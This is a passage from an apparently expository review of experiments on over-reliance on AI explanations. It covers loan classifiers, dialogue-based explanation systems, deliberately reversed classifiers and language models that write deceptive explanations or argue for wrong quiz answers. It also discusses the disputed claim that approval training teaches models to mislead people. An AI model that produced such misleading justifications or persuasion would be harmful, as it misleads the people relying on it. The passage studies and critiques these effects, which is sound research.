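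The scripted dialogue's higher accuracy fits this pattern. Its users accepted 14 percentage points more of the right advice than users given no explanation, but also 17 points more of the wrong advice. Their accuracy was still five points higher because right advice was more than twice as common. He and colleagues describe the scripted group's accuracy as clearly higher, but the gain seems to come from following a fairly good classifier more often, not from judging its advice better.

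The agent group also accepted right advice 11 points more often than the no-explanation group, but it accepted wrong advice 23 points more often, so its accuracy was only one point higher.

Everyone saw the same three wrong decisions, so these figures reflect differences between people more than differences between errors. The classifier was highly confident in two of these decisions. Such errors may be especially hard to spot because the applicant's features point towards the wrong answer, and so will a faithful explanation. One unusual applicant also makes up a third of the evidence on wrong advice, so three other errors might have given a quite different F.

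### What happened before the advice appeared

Explanations seem to have influenced users' first answers too. Aishwarya found that even before seeing the classifier's advice on a case, both scripted-dialogue groups agreed with the classifier more than the no-explanation group did. The features they named as important were also closer to the classifier's own. They had probably learned how the classifier works from its explanations of earlier applicants.

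Aishwarya calls this passive understanding and counts it as a benefit of dialogue. But the classifier was wrong about three applicants in ten, and users who learn to decide as it does may also repeat its mistakes. For example, a user might learn that the classifier weighs credit history heavily and start doing the same. If an applicant's credit history is misleading, the user's first answer would then be wrong, the classifier's advice would agree with it, and the user would have no reason to look further.

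The switch fraction and RSR miss this kind of influence because they cover only initial disagreements, but F includes it. The two-stage design treats the first answer as the user's independent opinion. That assumption is less safe for the tenth applicant than for the first, because the user may have absorbed earlier advice by then. Researchers could measure how much users absorbed by having them judge a final set of applicants without advice, including some of the kind the classifier gets wrong.

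### An illusion of having understood?

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave users an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands something better than one does. If so, people who had asked the classifier questions felt they knew how it worked, overestimated it, and followed its advice even when it was wrong.

The paper's abstract reports that dialogue led to better understanding than the dashboard. The test of that hypothesis found no significant difference, and the scores in Aishwarya's thesis are nearly identical:

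| Measure | Dashboard | Scripted dialogue | Criteria dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The explanations helped me understand the influential features" (1–5) | 4.09 | 4.24 | 4.06 |
| "I can understand why the system gave these explanations" (1–5) | 4.13 | 3.95 | 4.03 |
| Match between the user's top three features and the classifier's ranking (0–1) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The statements in the table paraphrase the questionnaire. The no-explanation group scored 0.79 on the match between features, so people learned something about the classifier from explanations, but no more from a dialogue than from a dashboard.

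According to the abstract, dialogue also led to higher trust. In the paper's analysis, people with a dashboard or a scripted dialogue found the system more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but the dashboard and dialogue groups did not differ significantly. Explanations did not significantly affect the other two trust scores, for reliability and for trust in general. Aishwarya found effects on both in an analysis that did not adjust for people's general tendency to trust. The questionnaire that measured this tendency apparently came after the ten cases, so the explanations might already have influenced the answers, and adjusting for them could hide a real effect on trust.

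Some of the paper's correlations fit the idea of an illusion of understanding. People who felt that the explanations had helped them understand the features agreed with the advice more often (a correlation of 0.25) and had a lower RSR (−0.29). However, people whose top three features matched the classifier's also had a lower RSR (−0.30). Over-reliance was therefore linked about as strongly to knowing which features the classifier uses as to feeling that one understands them, and knowing the features does not show users when the classifier is wrong.

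The agent group is also hard to explain this way. It had the lowest RSR, and its users' top three features matched the classifier's significantly less well than in the other groups with explanations. On all three scales, their average trust was lower than in the dashboard and scripted-dialogue groups, though not significantly. If an illusion had led them to rely more despite knowing less, they should also have felt that they could trust the system. Average confidence in the final answers did not differ significantly between the groups either.

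Participants also answered the questions about understanding after making all ten decisions, so some may have decided that the explanations made sense because they had already followed the advice. People with a general tendency to trust reported more understanding and had a lower RSR, which could produce part of the correlation without any illusion.

A direct test would compare how well people think they understand the classifier with how well they can predict or describe what it does. He and colleagues measured both feelings and knowledge, but on scales that can't be compared. The results also fit a simpler account, in which the explanations gave people reasons to follow the advice but no good way to find out when it was wrong. He (2025) states the claim more cautiously in the summary of *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, a dissertation that reprints the experiment, writing that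 such interfaces "may induce" the illusion.

### Did the agent make things worse?

According to the abstract, the GPT-4 agent amplified over-reliance. Users in the agent group were the least likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong, with an RSR of 11 percent. This was significantly lower than with the dashboard (29 percent), but the paper reports no significant difference from the scripted dialogue (23 percent) or the criteria dialogue (26 percent). The evidence is therefore weaker for the claim that a better conversation makes people rely more on wrong advice, because that claim depends on comparing the agent with the other dialogues.

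The researchers preregistered the other four conditions, recording their hypotheses and plans before collecting data, and added the agent as a follow-up. The thesis from July 2023 already has the full results for the original four groups, so the agent's users must have joined later. Random assignment makes groups comparable only if people are assigned from the same pool, and those who joined later may have differed in ways that affect reliance, such as their familiarity with chatbots.

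The agent also differed from the scripted dialogues in several ways. Users could phrase their own questions, the agent wrote its own answers, and users saw a different mix of explanations. The agent's users asked for the chart of important features more often than users of the scripted dialogues, yet learned less about which features mattered. Perhaps they read the agent's prose and paid less attention to the chart. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same explanations in the same order, but including the agent's wording for only one group.

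GPT-4 is also far behind current models, and a newer one could change the result in either direction. It might write more convincing defences of wrong advice, or more often detect that an explanation makes no sense and alert the user.

### Financial advice and detecting lies

An earlier experiment with financial advice points in a similar direction. In *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) built a simplified robo-adviser, a program that recommends life-insurance plans. European law requires sellers to explain such recommendations in terms of the client's own characteristics, so that the client can make an informed decision. The researchers tested whether these explanations help people decide in an informed way.

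One study compared no explanation with explanations in two styles, a "graphical" one that relied more on visuals and a "dialogic" one that relied more on text. Explanations improved neither understanding nor appropriate reliance, but the dialogic style made people trust the recommendations more, sometimes to their detriment. "Dialogic" here refers mainly to the form of presentation. The finding therefore suggests that a conversational style can raise trust without helping people judge the advice, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of letting them ask questions.

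By contrast, Lomo and Singh (2025) predict in *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance* that dialogue will help people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, because it encourages them to check the AI's claims and think more carefully. They propose an experiment in which people try to detect deception with an AI's help and get either static charts or explanations in a natural-language dialogue, but they report no results.

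The prediction is reasonable, but if a dialogue did better than static charts, the proposed comparison would not show why. Static charts don't let users choose what to see or talk to the system, and a dialogue allows both. A dashboard, which lets users choose what to see without a conversation, might do just as well as a dialogue, as it did in the loan experiment. Lomo and Singh list trust, confidence and learned knowledge as outcomes, but none of these shows whether people accept the right advice.

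### Signs of over-reliance during a conversation

Final decisions don't show how people came to accept bad advice. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in what people do while they talk to a language model. Their 77 participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers planted plausible false information in the chatbot's answers and measured over-reliance by how much of that information ended up in participants' final work.

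A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers grouped similar sequences of actions and checked which groups were associated with higher or lower over-reliance. People who relied less on the false information tended to read the task carefully at the start, work more independently after checking the chatbot's answer, and edit text after pasting it. Those who relied on it more tended to skip the first reading, copy whole sections and keep going back to the chatbot's answers.

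Some participants hesitated over an answer, asked the chatbot follow-up questions, and then adopted the false information anyway. Their questions were a sign of doubt, but they asked only the chatbot that had misled them. Judged by the number of questions they asked, these participants would have looked critical, much as the many requests in the beer study could be taken as a sign of careful checking.

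These are correlations, so they can't show that reading the task first protects people from errors. People who know more about a subject may both read more carefully and notice more mistakes. Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and imposed time limits that made it hard to finish without it, which probably increased copying. The measure also doesn't count correct information that people rejected.

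The tasks were open-ended, with no classifier and no single decision to accept or reject. A similar log from the loan experiment would be more informative, because each applicant has a right answer. For example, researchers could check whether people who edited the applicant's profile rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.

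## What happens when the system explains a wrong decision?

In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, only three of the ten decisions were wrong, and these were ordinary errors by a fairly good classifier. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding* (2025), Feustel, Schindler and colleagues deliberately built a classifier to be wrong. They trained one classifier on correctly labelled data and another on the same data with every label reversed, so the second tended to approve loan applicants it should have rejected and reject those it should have approved.

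The researchers recruited 80 native English speakers from the UK. Each person used only one of the two classifiers, in two dialogues, one about a loan application and one about diabetes risk. Participants filled in a form with the details of a case, such as savings or blood glucose, received a prediction, and asked about it in their own words. The system could show how much each feature counted, give a counterfactual or show an example. In one of the two dialogues, it could also offer background arguments, short statements about the subject such as why lenders care about savings.

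After each dialogue, participants rated how much they agreed with the prediction system's decisions and how plausible they found them, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Feustel and colleagues predicted that background arguments would raise both ratings for the correctly trained classifier and lower both for the reversed one. This is reasonable, since someone who has just learned why lenders like savings might notice when a classifier counts savings against an applicant.

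The table compares dialogues in which participants received no background arguments with those in which they did.

| Subject | Classifier | Dialogues (without, with) | Agreement | Corrected p | Plausibility | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | correct | 25, 15 | 3.56 → 3.67 | 0.98 | 3.76 → 3.73 | 0.94 |
| Loans | reversed | 27, 13 | 3.30 → 4.15 | 0.03 | 3.33 → 4.08 | 0.09 |
| Diabetes | correct | 24, 16 | 3.62 → 4.19 | 0.22 | 3.62 → 4.25 | 0.10 |
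| Diabetes | reversed | 23, 17 | 3.13 → 3.12 | 0.93 | 3.22 → 3.47 | 0.52 |
| Both | correct | 49, 31 | 3.59 → 3.94 | 0.48 | 3.69 → 4.00 | 0.27 |
| Both | reversed | 50, 30 | 3.22 → 3.57 | 0.37 | 3.28 → 3.73 | 0.13 |

Contrary to the prediction, the arguments did not significantly raise the ratings of the correct classifier, and they did not lower those of the reversed one. Only one difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests: people who read background arguments agreed more with the reversed loan classifier, the opposite of what was predicted.

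That result is based on 13 dialogues. The researchers also corrected for only three comparisons at a time (loans, diabetes and both together), while the table contains twelve. Correcting for all twelve would raise the p-value to about 0.12.

In the combined figures, agreement was 0.35 points higher with background arguments for both the correct classifier and the reversed one, so the gap in agreement between the two was 0.37 points with or without the arguments. With so few participants, a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed, but nothing here suggests that the arguments helped people tell a good classifier from a bad one.

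The comparison also loses most of the benefit of random assignment. Background arguments were available in 80 dialogues, but participants used them in only 61, and the table counts the other 19 as dialogues without arguments. People who wanted to hear more may already have been more inclined to agree.

The agreement ratings also had no consequences, since nobody granted or lost a loan. Participants supplied the details of the cases themselves, so there was no record of whether an applicant had repaid. Some of the reversed classifier's decisions must have been right, because the ordinary classifier would have erred in those cases. The ratings therefore can't measure how often people accept right and wrong decisions.

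### An argument that fits either decision

The system's arguments may fail to expose a bad classifier because of how it selects them. The system first calculates feature importance using Shapley values, a game theory method that divides a prediction among the features. It then links the feature and the outcome to a general claim, such as "Savings are relevant for acquiring a credit". Each claim has a tree of arguments that support or attack it. The system picks an argument at random and moves down its branch if the user wants more.

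The claim is only that savings matter, not that they helped or hurt this applicant, so the same argument can follow an approval or a rejection by either classifier. In the paper's sample dialogue, a user asks why they would be rejected, and the system answers that their checking account had the most influence. When the user asks for more detail, the system adds that lenders often view it positively when income is paid directly into the account. Even if true, this doesn't explain why the account counted against the user. When the user then asks how the loan's duration affects the outcome, the system replies about the loan's purpose.

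Feustel and colleagues describe the explanations as technically faithful. This is fair for the feature-importance charts, which describe the classifier. But the background arguments describe lending, and a reversed classifier will often do the opposite of what they recommend. These arguments can make its decision seem based on sound lending reasoning when it isn't.

*Enhancing Model Transparency* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2024) includes a transcript from an earlier study in which a user noticed the contradiction. The reversed classifier had accepted an application for 14,680 euros, and the chart showed the large amount as the main reason for accepting it. The user asked why a large loan should improve their chances, and the system replied that larger loans may be riskier for lenders. The user then asked whether, if that was true, the bars in the chart should be reversed.

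The user's objection identified exactly what was wrong with the classifier, but the system responded as if the user had not understood. It offered another explanation, but had none left about the amount, so it proposed a counterfactual instead. Later the user asked why their savings counted against them, and the system gave an argument for why savings help. The user objected again, with a long row of question marks and exclamation marks, and the system gave another argument for the same point.

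Background arguments may also reduce how much users see about the classifier itself. In the 2025 study, participants saw counterfactuals in 71 percent of dialogues without access to background arguments and in 36 percent of those with it. A counterfactual can expose a reversed classifier, for example by showing that a rejected applicant would have got the loan with lower savings. The paper interprets the drop as a change in how users explore. But the system offered background arguments first and used counterfactuals when it had none, so its design probably caused much of the drop.

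### Did people notice the reversed classifier?

The 2024 study had the same basic design, with 32 participants and a classifier that predicted whether Titanic passengers survived instead of whether people had diabetes. According to the 2025 paper, participants still agreed strongly with the reversed classifier. The researchers suggest that participants could not easily separate the prediction from the explanation, because one chat assistant delivered both, and so may have rated the assistant as a whole. In the 2025 study, they therefore presented the two as separate systems.

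In the figures published in 2024, participants did not agree strongly with the reversed classifier. Their agreement averaged 2.50, compared with 3.75 for the correct classifier. It was 2.60 in dialogues with background arguments and 2.48 in the others. Plausibility was higher with background arguments, at 3.40 compared with 2.44, but the higher figure comes from only five dialogues and the difference was not significant (p = 0.14).

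The joint presentation does not seem to have hidden the classifier's faults, because separating the two systems did not make them easier to see. The gap in agreement between the correct and the reversed classifier shrank from 1.25 points in 2024 to about 0.4 in 2025, and average agreement with the reversed one rose above the midpoint of the scale.

The change of subject may explain this better. Many people know that women were more likely than men to survive the Titanic, so a classifier that predicts the opposite looks wrong immediately. Likewise, hardly anyone accepted the reversed tweet classifier's decisions in the study by Papenmeier and colleagues, because most people can recognise an insult. Fewer know what a given insulin level implies about diabetes. The two studies also had different participants, so this explanation is a guess.

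### When a language model writes the reasons

Nobody wrote the background arguments to defend a particular decision, but a language model can produce reasons for whichever answer it is asked to support. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured how such reasons affect people's beliefs about the news.

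In their experiment, 589 people in the US each rated 20 headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the label "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation. GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, wrote the explanations by completing the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers then filtered the explanations for relevance and quality.

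(The preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), gives the sample as 1,192, evidently because it includes people who judged trivia statements instead of headlines.)

The paper's regression gives these average ratings after the AI's verdict:

| Headline | Right label | Right label, explained | Wrong label | Wrong label, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
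| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Wrong labels changed people's beliefs more than the explanations did. Compared with a right label, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.25 points and lowered belief in true ones by the same amount. This was enough to make people who read explanations for wrong labels believe the false headlines more than the true ones.

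Danry and colleagues report larger effects for the explanations, 0.32 and 0.72 points. These are interaction terms, which measure how much an explanation's effect differs between conditions. The actual change is the sum of all the terms.

They also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Ratings of false headlines moved by 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. These figures measure only how far people moved, and people's first ratings seem to have leaned towards the truth already. That left less to change when the AI agreed with them than when it contradicted them, so the comparison doesn't show that the deceptive texts were more convincing as arguments.

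The extra effect of explanations did not appear with trivia. Among the 610 people who judged trivia statements, a wrong label raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points, and an explanation added almost nothing. Perhaps people knew so little about the trivia that the label was enough to persuade them.

The quality of the reasoning mattered for false headlines. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if the verdict must be right whenever the explanation is true. A valid explanation can still rest on a false premise. Suppose a system labels a headline about a bank's collapse as true "because the bank's owners announced it yesterday". If they had announced it, the headline would be right, so a reader would need to know about the bank to object. If the system had instead said "because banks can collapse", a reader could see without any research that the reason doesn't support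 the verdict.

When the AI called a false headline true, participants believed the headline significantly less if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid, by 0.35 points in the paper's analysis (p = 0.02). The average rating with an invalid explanation was about 2.35, close to the 2.39 for a wrong label alone, so invalid explanations seem to have added nothing to the label's effect. Validity made no significant difference when the AI called a true headline false.

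People who rated their own knowledge of a topic higher were slightly more likely to believe false headlines that came with deceptive explanations. But they gave these ratings after reading the explanations, which may have made them feel better informed.

### Arguing for a wrong answer in conversation

The headline readers could not reply. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) studied live conversations and paid people for correct answers, so being misled cost them money. The main study had 1,242 participants, of whom 888 took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some quiz takers worked alone, and others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz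 takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

A follow-up used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, with partly different questions. The table shows how often quiz takers answered correctly.

| Persuader | Quiz takers working alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
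| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Quiz takers resisted many wrong arguments, but the conversations pulled them towards whichever answer the persuader defended, and they were no better at telling right from wrong than their own knowledge would have made them. People working alone chose the right answer 70.2 percent of the time and the wrong one 29.8 percent, a difference of about 40 points. With Claude, they chose the right answer 82.4 percent of the time when it argued for that answer, and the wrong one 44.9 percent of the time when it argued for that, a difference of 37.5 points. With human persuaders the difference stayed at 40 points, and with DeepSeek it fell from 51 to 41.

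The result for Claude depends a little on the measure. Liu and colleagues also report that quiz takers complied with 88.6 percent of Claude's right arguments and 45.7 percent of its wrong ones, a difference of 43 points. With two possible answers, complying with a right argument should mean answering correctly, so the 88.6 percent does not fit well with the 82.4 percent for accuracy. Even the higher figure would be only slightly better than working alone.

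Compliance with Claude's wrong arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while compliance with its right arguments did not fall significantly. The pattern was the same with DeepSeek. Quiz takers may have been learning to recognise bad arguments, or at least to distrust a partner they had caught in an error.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's trust in a model follows its record. Participants discussed five reasoning questions, many of them about physics, with a language model that was always right, right half the time, or always wrong on the first four. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, their trust followed the model's record. A model that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21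 percent. Without that feedback, the model that had been right persuaded them 38 percent of the time, and the one that had been wrong 48 percent.

Arguing for a true answer gave the model little advantage. In the first experiment, with 123 students and the OpenAI model GPT-4.5, the model persuaded people of a false answer 82 percent of the time on the last question and of a true one 76 percent of the time. The difference was not significant. Both rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that participants felt least sure about. Across the experiments, true answers had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

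The two papers disagree about whether people learn without help, possibly because their questions differed in difficulty. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues got 49 percent of the questions right on their own, no better than guessing, compared with about 70 percent in the quiz. People who know the answer to a question can notice when the model is wrong and become more suspicious of it, but a loan applicant or a patient with a diagnosis may never be able to tell.

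### Deception and honest mistakes

In all three of these experiments, researchers had a language model defend answers they knew were wrong. A bank's explanation system normally has no such instruction. When its classifier makes a mistake, the system reports the features that led to it. An honest system has to give the classifier's actual reasons even if they look strange. The chart honestly showed savings counting against an applicant, which a deceptive system would have left out, and at least one user realized from it that the classifier was reversed.

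People's response to a plausible reason for a wrong answer does carry over, because a reader would react to the same text in the same way if an honest system had produced it by mistake. Danry and colleagues call any explanation that supports a wrong label deceptive, regardless of intent, and GPT-3 was only completing a sentence. Users also can't easily infer intent from a conversation. After the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were errors, and how likely it was that the adviser had instructions to mislead. For the model that was always wrong on the first four questions, the average ratings out of 7 were 5.7 for errors and 5.9 for instructions to mislead.

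In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues linked part of Claude's advantage over human persuaders to confident words such as "absolutely" and "completely". A language model that turns a classifier's reasons into prose could also use these words when explaining an unintentional error.

Training might also make a model misleading without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train language models on human approval, which rewards answers that look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this training made wrong answers more convincing. In one version of the experiment, people judged 41 percent of wrong answers about a long text to be correct before the training and 65 percent after it. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the code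 that could account for much of this increase. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. It is still plausible that training on approval makes models misleading, but the 2024 study is not good evidence for it.

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. The persuaders could invent evidence and answer each objection, and the headline explanations had been filtered. None of this applies to a feature-importance chart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the explanations were not written to mislead, the effect on wrong advice was small. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They followed right advice 69.9 percent of the time without explanations and 74.6 percent with them.

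An honest explanation can help reveal an error if users have something to check it against. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people judged claims with an AI's help and could compare its explanations with the evidence. They reported using the explanations 55.5 percent of the time when the AI was right and 48.1 percent when it was wrong. One participant wrote that reading them sometimes exposed "errors in the AI's logic". The difference is modest and self-reported, but it is in the direction Feustel and colleagues had hoped for.

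## Does better understanding of the classifier lead to better decisions?

People who favour explanation dialogues often argue that asking questions helps users understand a classifier, and that users who understand it will know when to follow it. Researchers have mostly tested the first claim. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, dialogue users understood the classifier no better than dashboard users, but in three other experiments, people did better on tests about a classifier when they could ask questions. Participants in those three experiments were not asked to accept or reject a classifier's decision on a particular case.

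### Choosing among three classifiers

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested whether a conversation helps people make sense of explanations of image classifiers. Their 120 participants each saw five images. For each image, three classifiers gave the same label, so participants had only the explanations to help them pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. The classifiers' actual accuracies were 84, 72 and 57 percent. In one example, all three classifiers label a picture "Siamese cat". The best one relies on the cat's head and body, while another relies partly on the background.

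Half the participants then had a text conversation with what they believed was an AI system, but a human expert wrote the replies. The other half read an explanation on their own for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Everyone then repeated the test. Some participants in each half saw explanations made with LIME, which fits a simple model around one image to estimate which regions mattered. The others saw heatmaps made with Grad-CAM.

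| Explanation | Activity | Picked the best classifier | Felt understanding (1–7) | Trust in the explanation method (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.15 → 4.92 |
| LIME | reading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.37 → 4.36 |
| Heatmap | conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.40 → 5.19 |
| Heatmap | reading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

With both kinds of explanation, conversation improved people's choices by about 12 percentage points more than reading did, or a little over half an image out of five. Some of this gain may have come from extra information, because the experts could explain what a deep learning model is or what the colours in a heatmap mean, while the readers had only the page. Adding a third group that read the experts' answers to common questions would show how much the chance to ask adds.

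The paper also reports that conversation increased "acceptance" of the explanations. The term comes from the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory of why people take up new technology, and covers how useful people find the explanations, how easy they find them to use, and whether they would want them in future. It does not cover whether people accept a classifier's decision. All three scores rose by 0.6 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale after a conversation, and most fell after reading. The trust questions were also about the explanation method.

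How well people felt they understood the explanations was a poor guide to how well they chose between classifiers. After a conversation, people shown LIME explanations felt they understood them almost as well as people shown heatmaps did. But the LIME group still picked the wrong classifier 47 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the heatmap group.

Zhang and colleagues selected images for which the more accurate classifiers had the more sensible explanations. This was reasonable, because they wanted to know whether people could use an explanation that contains useful information. But participants could therefore succeed by favouring whichever explanation looked most sensible, and that rule can fail when users judge a single decision. If a classifier labels a Birman cat as Siamese, a heatmap over the head and body will look sensible, because the two breeds have similar markings.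 Even the best of the three classifiers gets about one image in six wrong, and users cannot identify those images just from knowing that it is the best.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, measured understanding by asking people to predict a classifier's answers. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The experiment had three phases:

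- Participants judged a set of people without any help, which measured their intuition.
- They then studied further people. For each one they made a guess, saw the classifier's prediction and explanations, and predicted its answer for a slightly altered version of that person.
- Finally, they went back to the people from the first phase and predicted how the classifier would judge them.

One group got all the explanations at once in a written report. The other group clicked on questions in a chat window and saw only the answers they had asked for.

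The two groups had similar intuition at the start, but the group that asked questions did better in the final phase. The test statistic in the published version of Mindlin et al. implies that a random member of that group would outscore a random reader of the report about 65 percent of the time. The printed p-value of 0.004 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.007, which is still fairly strong evidence.

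The researchers recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded, among others, people who cited "work-life balance", a meaningless feature added to check attention, to justify their final answers. Some may have cited it because they had learned little, so the exclusions could have removed more poor learners from one group than from the other.

The group that asked questions did not feel they understood the classifier better, and they were no more confident in their final predictions. They also did no better on the altered cases during the learning phase, so their advantage appeared only at the end.

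People who asked more about individual features, such as what would happen if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same, tended to understand the classifier better (a correlation of 0.51). The best learners usually asked which features mattered most before trying such changes. Both the best and worst learners rated the what-if question as the least useful on the menu, so a designer who kept only the questions that users liked might remove one of the most instructive.

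This correlation is only suggestive. Better learners may be more curious, and the preprint by Mindlin and colleagues reported no significant correlation between any kind of question and final understanding. The published version adds an analysis that groups the questions by type.

The choice of subject probably helped too. In a pre-study with 80 computer science students, the classifier predicted diabetes from medical measurements. Some students looked up terms online or guessed, and they struggled to remember numerical thresholds. The researchers then switched to predicting income, where most features are everyday categories such as occupation. The beer and thyroid dialogues depended on numerical thresholds, so their users may have learned less than these results suggest. Participants also chose from a fixed menu. Mindlin and Cimiano (2025) have since examined the range of designs between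 static explanations and free-form chat in *Dialogue-Based XAI Approaches*.

The prediction test measures whether people can predict the classifier's answer, not whether they can tell when it is wrong. The researchers deliberately did not distinguish between the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions. If it wrongly placed someone's income below 50,000 dollars, participants scored a point for predicting that answer.

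### Finding the answer faster

*TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) compared its chat system with a popular explanation dashboard. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with little or no knowledge of machine learning, and 13 machine learning professionals. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions about a classifier that predicts diabetes using the chat, and five similar ones using the dashboard. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for a certain patient. Participants could also answer that they couldn't work it out.

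| Participants | Tool | Gave an answer | Right, when they answered | Right, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Healthcare workers | chat | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Professionals | dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Professionals | chat | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

People were also about twice as fast with the chat, taking a median of 76 seconds per question compared with 159 with the dashboard. Most preferred the chat, though only 7 of the 13 professionals said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard. One professional said they would "almost always rather look at the data myself".

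Slack and colleagues conclude that their chat system helps people understand a classifier's predictions much better than existing tools do, but their test mainly measured how easily people could look up information. Participants could type a test question into the chat almost word for word, while with the dashboard they often had to find the right tab, select the patient and rank the features. Two questions about the most important features for a single prediction accounted for nearly half of all mistakes made with the dashboard. Unlike Mindlin and colleagues, the researchers did not test what people still knew once they no longer had the chat.

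Being able to look things up quickly is still useful. The researchers compared their system with a list of 31 typical questions about AI systems and found that it could handle 30 of them, including how accurate the predictions are, which users of the beer dialogue could not ask. But an overall accuracy figure does not show which patients' predictions are wrong, and nobody in the study had to decide whether to accept a prediction.

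### Why knowing the rule is not enough

A person can know exactly how a classifier works and still be unable to spot its mistakes. Suppose a bank's decision tree approves everyone with at least 5,000 euros in savings. Two applicants have 8,000 euros each. One will repay the loan. The other lost their job last week, which the bank's data does not record, and will default. Someone who knows the tree would get full marks on a test of predicting its decisions. But the tree approves both applicants for the same reason, so even faithful explanations give this person no basis for accepting one approval and rejecting the other.

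Users who rely only on the recorded features and the classifier's rule have to treat applicants with identical features alike. Among those applicants, they will accept right and wrong decisions at the same rate, so H − F is zero. To do better, they need information that the classifier was not given.

Understanding the classifier becomes useful when a user knows something relevant that the classifier doesn't consider. A loan officer who has heard that an applicant lost their job, and knows that the decision tree ignores employment, can see that the approval doesn't account for the job loss. An officer who knew about the job loss but didn't know that the tree ignores employment might assume that the classifier had already accounted for it.

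In the loan experiment, understanding alone did not seem to protect people from wrong advice. Those who better understood which features mattered to the classifier more often gave up a right answer to follow such advice.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The illusion of explanatory depth may have contributed to over-reliance in the loan experiment. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil first demonstrated it in 2002, using everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

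People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). One proposed cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. A chart of important features could easily encourage this assumption, because a user who learns that income and savings matter most may still not know how the classifier combines them.

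Discovering a particular gap in their knowledge may not be the only reason people's ratings drop. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion. Perhaps trying to explain anything makes people more modest about what they know.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who had seen explanations of a classifier. Participants imagined they were private lenders and studied a table of loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Red or blue shading, based on Shapley values, showed how much each feature raised or lowered the risk. Participants could also invent a loan request and see its prediction. The researchers guided 40 people through the study by video call, and 107 did it alone online. Everyone rated their understanding several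 times on a seven-point scale.

| When participants rated their understanding | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the classifier decides | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

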